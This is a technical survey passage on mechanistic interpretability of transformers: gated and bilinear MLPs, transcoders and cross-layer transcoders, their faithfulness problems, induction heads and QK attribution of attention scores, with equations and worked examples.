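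In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classify gated neurons from their weights alone, using the cosine similarities between the three vectors. Suppose $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both point along a direction for "the next word is *review*", and $w_{\text{gate}}$ points along one for "a verb comes next". When the stream indicates a verb, the neuron strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review", which they call conditional enrichment. If $w_{\text{out}}$ pointed the opposite way, the neuron would weaken that evidence, which they call conditional depletion.

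In all 12 models they examined, the median cosine between $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative near the end. They suggest that earlier neurons build up representations of concepts, while later ones sharpen the prediction by removing what is no longer needed. They also found many neurons whose two read vectors are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept, so each neuron detects it in two ways.

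This analysis needs no text and takes little compute to run on every neuron, but it does not show how often a neuron is active or what its directions mean. The labels also depend on the gate being positive. When the gate is slightly negative, a conditional enrichment neuron weakens the evidence instead.

A mixture-of-experts layer adds a further condition:

$$m(x) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}} r_e(x)\, m_e(x)$$

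Here $m_e$ is the MLP of expert $e$ and $r_e(x)$ is the weight that the routing layer gives it. A neuron in an expert that the router has not chosen adds nothing to the output, however well its read vectors match the input. Researchers therefore need the router's weights as well as the neuron's to know when the neuron will act. A scoring method that treated the router's choice as a constant, as RelP treats attention weights, would not explain why the model used a particular expert.

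Arora and colleagues suggest that gating and routing may both help neuron-level analysis, because gates may let a layer hold more features without losing sparsity and routers restrict each token to a few experts. They did not test this explanation, and the Llama and Gemma 2 models in their experiments do not use mixtures of experts.

### Bilinear MLPs

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that researchers have usually treated MLPs as irreducible because of their nonlinear activation function. A bilinear MLP keeps the gated structure but removes $g$:

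$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\big(W_{\text{gate}}\,x \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies two linear functions of $x$, but its output now depends only on products of pairs of input coordinates. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to analyse the whole layer from its weights.

Take one output direction $u$, such as a row of the unembedding matrix or the direction of an SAE latent. If $c_a = u \cdot w_{out,a}$ is how far neuron $a$ writes along $u$, the layer's output in that direction is

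$$u \cdot m(x) = \sum_a c_a\,(w_{\text{gate},a} \cdot x)(w_{\text{up},a} \cdot x) = x^T Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a\, w_{\text{gate},a}\, w_{\text{up},a}^T$$

The entry $Q_{ij}$ gives the weight of the product $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, we can replace $Q$ with the symmetric matrix $\tfrac{1}{2}(Q + Q^T)$ without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ at right angles to one another, so

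$$u \cdot m(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The layer's output along $u$ is now a weighted sum of squares with no interactions between the terms, and this holds exactly for every input. Stacking the matrices $Q$ for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor (an array with three indices) that describes the whole layer.

A single neuron that computes $x_1 x_2$ shows how to read the result. Its symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

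$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

At (1, 1) the terms are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. At (1, 0) both terms are ¼ and cancel, so the output is 0. A positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size can therefore indicate an AND.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories. One SAE latent after an MLP promotes positive words such as "good" at tokens such as "not". Its matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. An input latent that promotes negative words contributes about equally to the two corresponding terms, which have opposite signs and cancel unless a latent for negation is also present. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output latent's activation. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but in models of up to 335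 million parameters, approximations using two eigenvectors had correlations above 0.75 for most latents on inputs where the latent was active.

The decomposition is exact, but its usefulness depends on the choice of $u$. In deep models, $u$ usually comes from an SAE, so the analysis still depends on the SAE's training data. Training one SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. The eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, while features in superposition are not, so an eigenvector may mix several features.

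The main drawback is that the model's MLPs have to be bilinear. In small models trained on the same amount of data, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished (1.337 versus 1.336).

An existing SwiGLU model can also be converted into a bilinear one. Its activation function is $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta = 1$, which becomes the linear function $z/2$ when $\beta$ is lowered to 0. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ gradually in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained the model on 280 million more. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the converted model has different weights from the original, so an exact analysis of the converted model is not exact for the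 original.

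## Transcoders: replacing an MLP with a sparse one

Unlike conversion to a bilinear MLP, a transcoder leaves the model as it is. Researchers train a second, sparser network to imitate the MLP. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP and $m(x)$ the vector that comes out, a transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert m(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

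A transcoder is itself an MLP, with a much wider hidden layer than the original MLP and few units active at once. An SAE trained on the original MLP's output has the same architecture and sparsity penalty, but $m(x)$ is both its input and its target. A perfect SAE would therefore return each vector unchanged, while a perfect transcoder would compute the same function as the original MLP.

Other researchers had suggested the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda were the first to test it in detail, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They wanted to describe what an MLP does on all inputs, whereas SAE-based methods could describe it only for one text at a time.

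### Links between latents in different layers

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the stream. Suppose latent $i$ in one layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. It adds $z_i d_i$ to the stream, where it stays. A latent $j$ in a later layer reads the stream at the same position through its encoder direction $e_j$, so latent $i$ contributes

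$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

to the value of latent $j$ before its ReLU. If $d_i = (2, 0, 1)$ and $e_j = (1, 3, 0)$, the dot product is 2 on every text. The contribution is 1 when $z_i$ is 0.5 and 0 when latent $i$ is inactive. (Normalisation also divides each contribution by a number that depends on the text.)

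SAE latents do not allow this split. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the link between two latents depends on the MLP's derivatives. These change with the input, as they did for the "river bank" neuron, ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$). A transcoder could represent that neuron as a latent with encoder direction (1, 1) and bias −1.5. The link from $x_1$ is then always 1, and the bias shows the threshold. The fixed link alone does not determine whether the later latent will activate, because that also depends on the latent's other inputs.

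The split also works across positions if researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their values on a given text. Through one head, latent $i$ at position $s$ then contributes $A_{ts}\, z_i\, (e_j^T W_O W_V\, d_i)$ to latent $j$ at position $t$, and the factor in parentheses again depends only on the model's parameters.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to find the tokens that directly activate a latent, by taking the dot product of its encoder direction with every token's embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent seems to respond to Eastern European surnames.

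To test the method, the researchers tried to work out what some latents meant before reading any text that activated them. They traced contributions to one ninth-layer latent from earlier latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it activates on semicolons inside citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed the guess.

### Comparisons with SAEs

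Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, replacing the MLP with a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction of it. They chose the learning rate using only transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents.

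Such tests cannot show whether the latents match the units the model uses, because nobody knows what those units are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories in which each MLP keeps only its 8 most active neurons out of 8,192. These neurons are much easier to describe than ordinary ones, and the MLP's output is exactly a sum of 8 known write vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active. The normalised error was 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. The cosine similarity between each neuron's write vector and the closest latent averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

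This favours transcoders, but the MLP in this test had the same form as a transcoder, so an exact copy was possible. The transcoder did not learn that copy, although its output was almost exactly right.

### Skip transcoders

An ordinary MLP is harder to copy. With 32 active latents, a transcoder's matrix of derivatives has rank 32 at most, while many more of an MLP's neurons can be active at once. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear map from input to output:

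$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ can reproduce the roughly linear part of the MLP, so the latents can represent the rest. The table compares skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, all with 32 active latents. The description score again measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description of it.

| Model | Description score, SAE | Description score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
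|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A plain transcoder on Pythia-160M scored 78.7% for description but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. Most of the gain in interpretability therefore came from changing the target, while the skip connection brought the loss back down. Absorption was about as common as in SAEs. The skip connection moves part of the MLP's function into a dense matrix, $W_{skip}$, which no latent describes and which Paulo and colleagues did not try to interpret.

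### Cross-layer transcoders

Several MLPs in succession often strengthen the same feature, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a new latent every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, let each latent write to several layers. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

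$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

A crosscoder latent, in contrast, reads from all of its layers at once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer. In attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

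Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced every MLP, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

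The links fixed by the weights were harder to interpret at this scale. Many pairs of latents have large dot products that seem to come from interference rather than from any mechanism. The links became clearer when the researchers kept only latents active on addition problems.

Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters than per-layer ones. The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers, according to the parameter formula in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them. A 36-layer model needs 36 encoders and 666 decoders, compared with 36 of each for per-layer transcoders.

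In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and compared ways of choosing the active latents. The usual JumpReLU version left 32.17% of the variance unexplained with 452 active latents, and 41% of its latents were dead. Keeping exactly 10 latents in every layer, or 360 in total, left 27.64% unexplained and only 3% dead. Their own method keeps the 360 strongest latents across all layers, which lowered the unexplained variance slightly, to 27.07%. It assigned 14 latents to layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, to the last layer, partly because latents from earlier layers already write to it.

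### GPT-2's greater-than task

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 37. Hanna and colleagues had already traced this to particular MLP neurons that boost years after the given one and suppress earlier ones, so the task is a useful test for transcoders.

Dunefsky and colleagues applied a per-layer transcoder to the most important of these MLPs. They kept only the latents or neurons whose activations varied most across 100 versions of the prompt. With fewer than 24 units, latents reproduced the behaviour better than neurons did. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, apparently because it boosted all years about equally. The transcoder never fully matched the original model's performance. Its most variable latents activated on years in a certain range and boosted the years after them.

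The interpretability company Goodfire used the same task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent replication of cross-layer transcoders. The best transcoder had 589,824 latents, of which 79 were active on average, and predicted the right token 59% of the time. Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", picked out the most influential latents, and measured how much each one boosted every possible ending for every possible starting year.

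They found latents related to comparing numbers without knowing beforehand where to look. One of these activated before the largest number in a sequence, including in lists of prices and percentages. But the latents matched the known neurons only loosely. The latent with the most influence on "18" mainly boosted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One influential latent favoured small numbers, which is wrong for the task, and another boosted even numbers after odd ones.

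Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant structure but gives a less clear picture than the neurons did, possibly in part because the researchers chose latents from a single prompt, while the neuron study combined many prompts. The replication therefore supports using cross-layer transcoders to find candidate latents, but it did not recover the known rule.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

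Transcoders also found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (July 2025), argue that transcoders break one general operation into many small pieces. For example, if an MLP turns any country's vector into its capital's vector by multiplying it by one matrix, a transcoder may need a separate latent for every country, because each latent can write in only one direction.

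Their alternative, called a MOLT, replaces latents with whole matrices that switch on and off:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor determines how active transform $t$ is, and the matrix $U_t V_t$ determines what it does to the input. In the example, one transform that is active on any request for a capital could handle every country. To save parameters, the matrices have ranks from 32 to 512, and the number of transforms doubles each time the rank halves. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related design, the mixture of decoders, whose matrices can have full rank but must share parameters.

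On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error at equal L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs, though, because a transform of rank 512 counts as one active unit, the same as a transcoder latent that writes in one direction.

Researchers can learn what activates a transform by reading the texts on which it is active, as they do for latents. Working out what its matrix does is harder and requires SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer. Some of the results were redundant, such as a "France" transform that turned a "France" latent into a "Paris" latent.

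### The right output by a different route

All these methods train a replacement to match the MLP's outputs, but different computations can give the same outputs. This is less of a problem for an SAE, which only describes a vector. A transcoder is supposed to show how the model computes its outputs, so one that computes them differently gives a false explanation, even if its latents are easy to interpret and its error is low.

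Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, constructs a simple case. The "model" takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate can do exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate of the training data is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right latents, one for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

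Olah then makes 5% of the training data identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learns an extra latent for that point:

$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the dot product at $p$ is 3, the activation is 1, and the latent writes exactly $p$. The correct solution needs three active latents at $p$, so the sparsity penalty favours the single latent. The three ordinary latents shift their directions slightly so that they are no longer active at $p$.

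The transcoder's output matches the model's at $p$ but not near it. If the first input coordinate rises to 1.1, the first three coordinates of the model's output are (1.1, 1, 1). The new latent's activation also rises to 1.1, so it writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) to those coordinates. The transcoder has memorised $p$, which has no special role in the model.

Olah found that such latents appear when the combined effect of repetition and the sparsity penalty is strong. A language model might memorise a repeated passage, and a latent for that passage would then be correct. But the transcoder's output on the passage is the same whether or not the model memorised it.

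A per-layer transcoder can diverge in this way only to a limited extent, because it must match the model after every layer with only one nonlinearity. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge more. Suppose the first MLP computes feature B from A, and the second computes C from B. One latent that reads A can write B to the first MLP's output and C to the second's. The outputs are right, but the resulting diagram shows A causing C directly, so it would not predict that removing B from the real model also removes C.

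The training penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each latent's activation by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Two decoder vectors of length 1 on the same latent have a joint length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, whereas the same vectors on two separate latents have lengths that add up to 2. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this effect in a small Boolean model with a known circuit, where a cross-layer transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps.

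Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents activating each other in turn, which the cross-layer version hid. They also changed latents' activations and compared the effects with those of the same changes in the real model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

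### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. At $p$, the model's Jacobian for the first three coordinates is the identity, since each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent's Jacobian has a 1 in every entry, because raising any input raises all three outputs. The squared difference between the two matrices is 6, although the outputs are identical. Computing full Jacobians during training would be too expensive, but multiplying both by a random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate of the same penalty:

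$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v \rVert^2$$

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent, although some of the ordinary latents still pointed slightly in the wrong direction. A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty by using barely active latents to match the derivatives. For example, a latent that computes ReLU($10x - 9.9$) has an activation of only 0.1 at $x = 1$ but a derivative of 10. Olah adds that a perfect match may not be desirable, because if a feature in superposition is spread over ten neurons, the MLP's Jacobian also contains traces of the other features those neurons represent.

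MOLTs match the MLP's derivatives better than transcoders do, even though they aren't trained to. Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians on the 18-layer model and found substantially higher similarity for MOLTs at equal L0. Enlarging the transcoders appeared to lower their similarity. MOLTs have an advantage here because a MOLT's Jacobian can have a much higher rank than its number of active transforms.

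### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for the parts of real transcoders that do match the MLP. In 13 open-source transcoders, they found a distinct group of latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like latents made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary but accounted for 58 to 83% of all activations.

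The neuron-like latents accounted for nearly all of the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron-like latents alone, and about 0.05 for all the others together. Neuron-like latents were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two million-latent transcoders from different random starting points, only about 22,000 latents appeared in both, and nearly half of those were neuron-like.

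They also tried replacing MLPs with only their most active neurons. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the output, which brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. The comparison may favour neurons because training the map used those predictions directly, which ordinary transcoder training does not.

The other latents may still be useful. Transcoders had latents for 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, while almost none of the phrases had neurons. It is unclear whether the model itself uses these phrases as units. A low similarity between Jacobians is also weaker evidence if, as Olah argues, part of the MLP's Jacobian comes from superposition.

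Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest starting each latent's encoder at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. On Gemma 3 4B, the share of latents whose encoders were similar to a neuron (similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. There were also fewer dead latents, and training was faster. This initialization keeps the dictionary closer to the MLP's neurons, but it makes the similarity less informative because it was present before training.

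### Why this does not work for attention

All the transcoders above take their input from a single token position, which is not enough to reproduce an attention head's output. Suppose a head in the first layer writes 1 at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" and −1 in "The key to the cabinet". A transcoder would receive the same vector at "cabinet" in both texts. If the two texts are equally common, it would minimise its squared error by outputting 0 for both.

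In later layers, the vector at "cabinet" may already reflect the subject, and a transcoder could then predict some of the head's output. But the prediction would rely on a correlation and would not show which position the head read.

Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. therefore leave the attention layers in place and treat the attention weights as fixed on each text. They can trace what a head's OV circuit carries from one position to another, but they can't explain why the head attends to the source position. A replacement for attention also needs the vectors at earlier positions as input, which multi-token transcoders use.

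## Attention heads: where they look and what they copy

Researchers can study an attention layer's heads one at a time instead of replacing the layer. The easiest thing to record is a head's attention map, a grid of the weights $A_{ij}$ that each position $i$ gives to each earlier position $j$. The map shows which positions the head attended to, but not why it attended to them or what effect this had.

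In one prompt, the writer recalls loving visits to Aunt Sally, then the text stops at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". A head that attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" might be selecting any name, an aunt's name, or whatever token followed the previous "Aunt". The attention map would be the same in all three cases. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the score behind each attention weight is a single number, which doesn't show how the two tokens interact.

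The attention map also omits the OV circuit. Suppose two heads have identical attention maps, and each gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose vector is (2, 0). If one head's OV circuit doubles the first coordinate and the other's sets it to zero, the first head writes 3.6 to that coordinate from this position and the second writes nothing.

### Induction heads

The induction head, which continues repeated sequences, is the standard example of a head that researchers understand. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next.

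An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. In the sequence A B … A, the induction head at the second A needs to find the token that came after the first A, but the vector at B initially holds no information about the token before it. A previous-token head adds this information by writing "the previous token was X" at each position, a feature that Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls prev(X).

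The induction head's QK circuit then gives a high score when the receiving position has X and the earlier position has prev(X). Its OV circuit turns a feature X into say(X), a direction that makes the model output X. In Barez and colleagues' example sequence, ABCAB, the head at the second B attends to C, which has prev(B), and writes say(C).

The product of the induction head's $W_Q^T W_K$ and the previous-token head's $W_O W_V$ relates features at the receiving position to features one step before the attended position. If this account of induction is right, the large entries should pair a feature with itself, so the matrix, written in terms of features, should be roughly diagonal with positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues looked at eigenvalues in 2021 because they had no way to extract the features.

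To find induction heads, researchers usually run the model on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention weight from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed its thresholds for both scores. Measuring copying also matters when tracing a head's behaviour back to training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a prefix-matching score alone was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction.

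Removing induction heads damages copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

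*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Induction heads and in-context learning do appear together during training, but the evidence from copying tasks is narrower than that claim. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in small models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt performance on a copying task about as much as removing the head, or more. Across its eight models, those with a stronger top induction head tended to gain more from context, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

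Standard models also spread copying over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 4 in models that have a separate copying mechanism.

### Expanding the score into pairs of features

QK attribution explains a head's attention score in terms of the features at the two positions. The score before the softmax is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the vector at each position when the other vector is fixed. So when both vectors are sums, the score is a sum over pairs of terms, one from each vector.

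Suppose an SAE on the residual stream gives each vector as a reconstruction plus an error:

$$x_i = \hat{x}_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \sum_a z_{a,i}\, d_a + b$$

Here $z_{a,i}$ is the activation of latent $a$ at position $i$, $d_a$ is its decoder direction and $b$ is the decoder's bias. With $M = W_Q^T W_K$, multiplying out gives

$$x_i^T M x_j = \underbrace{\sum_{a,c} z_{a,i}\, z_{c,j}\,(d_a^T M d_c)}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_a z_{a,i}\, d_a^T M b + \sum_c z_{c,j}\, b^T M d_c + b^T M b}_{\text{bias terms}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_i^T M x_j + \hat{x}_i^T M \varepsilon_j}_{\text{error terms}}$$

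Dividing the query-key dot product by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ gives the head's attention score. If the model normalises the residual stream first, researchers hold the normalisation's divisor fixed at its value on the text being studied, as in direct logit attribution.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". They found that two separate interactions cause the attention to "Sue". The table illustrates them with invented numbers and shows the feature strengths in brackets. Each product is the two strengths multiplied by the link $d_a^T M d_c$.

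| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after *Mary*" at "Sue" (1) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |

The feature pairs add up to 5.5. If the bias terms contribute 0.4 and the error terms −0.1, the total is 5.8. Most of the total comes from the two matching pairs, and the cross terms are small, as they were in the real model. A grid like this has rank 2, so no single query direction paired with a single key direction could reproduce it.

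The bias terms can also be informative. In the real example, the bias at the receiving position interacted with general name features at the other position, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

The link $d_a^T M d_c$ depends only on the weights, so one can look for features that affect attention without running the model. Liu and Deng (2026) did this for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They flagged latents that should focus a head's attention on a few other latents, then removed each flagged latent on a text where it was active. In 93 to 100% of comparisons, removing a flagged latent changed the head's attention more than removing an unflagged one of similar size at the same position.

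An attribution is hard to understand if its features are poorly described. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* lists the interacting feature pairs for many heads but notes that many of the automatic labels are poor. For example, it reports a latent that is labeled as being about product descriptions but activates in unrelated text.

### Competition between positions, and rotary encoding

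The expansion explains one score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. A high score elsewhere can therefore lower the weight on "Sally" without changing the attribution for "Sally". Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the other positions where a lowered score mattered.

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so terms that are the same for every $j$ cancel. Leaving normalisation aside, these include $b^T M b$ and the terms that pair a feature at the receiving position with the bias at the other position. The sign of a score therefore means little on its own. Liu and Deng found that the average score between features was positive in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B and negative in nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but this does not imply that Llama's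 heads attend less.

Rotary position encoding changes the matrix itself. The score becomes

$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. In a single plane that rotates by 60 degrees per token, a pair of features that contributes 1 at distance 0 contributes 0.5 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 3. The same two features can therefore attract attention at one distance and repel it at another.

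In some heads, attention depends almost entirely on position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies heads that attend a fixed distance back, which shows up as a diagonal line in the attention map. In each of these heads, the queries all point in nearly the same direction, and so do the keys. A token's content therefore barely affects the score, and the rotation from the rotary position embedding determines which position gets the most attention.

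### Three prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Earlier attribution graphs explained "Aunt Sally" with an arrow from the first mention of "Sally" to "Sally" in the output. Kamath and colleagues used a measure called head loadings to identify the heads responsible for this arrow, then applied QK attribution to them. These heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

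To test whether "name of an aunt or uncle" features make heads attend to "Sally", researchers reduced those features at "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of selected heads, about 3 to 10% of the model's total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads' OV circuits could still copy "Sally", so the edit tested only why the heads attended there. The researchers suspect they had to edit so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention weights of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

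They also found the heads that carried "Aunt" to the first "Sally", which is what previous-token heads do. The attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" and features for a title before a name at "Aunt", so on this prompt the heads responded to more than distance. The analysis ignored position, though, and cannot show how much of the attention came from the two tokens being adjacent.

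In the multiple-choice example, the model had to choose when World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier graph again had an arrow from "B" to the answer "B", which did not explain how the model chose that option. QK attribution showed "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. Some heads attended to these features by default, through the bias at the receiving position, and more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question.

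Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them on A or C, again on the key side. This changed the model's answer in a way that supported the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model marked 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had described the selection step differently in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model. In its account, certain heads use the number of the correct item as the query, item numbers as keys and the identities of the answer letters as values. The paper's low-dimensional description of what these heads copy worked poorly when the options had different labels from those used to derive it.

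The third prompt asked for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", or "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". Two sets of heads attended from the colour word to "banana". "Concordance heads" attended more when the colour was yellow, and "discordance heads" more when it was red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

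In the concordance heads, the interaction between the "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention score, and the interaction between "red" and "banana" lowered it. The discordance heads did the reverse. This fits the eigenvalues of $W_Q^T W_K$, which tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. A direction present at both positions raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative. The OV circuits then write "plausible property" in the concordance heads and "discordant statement" in the discordance heads.

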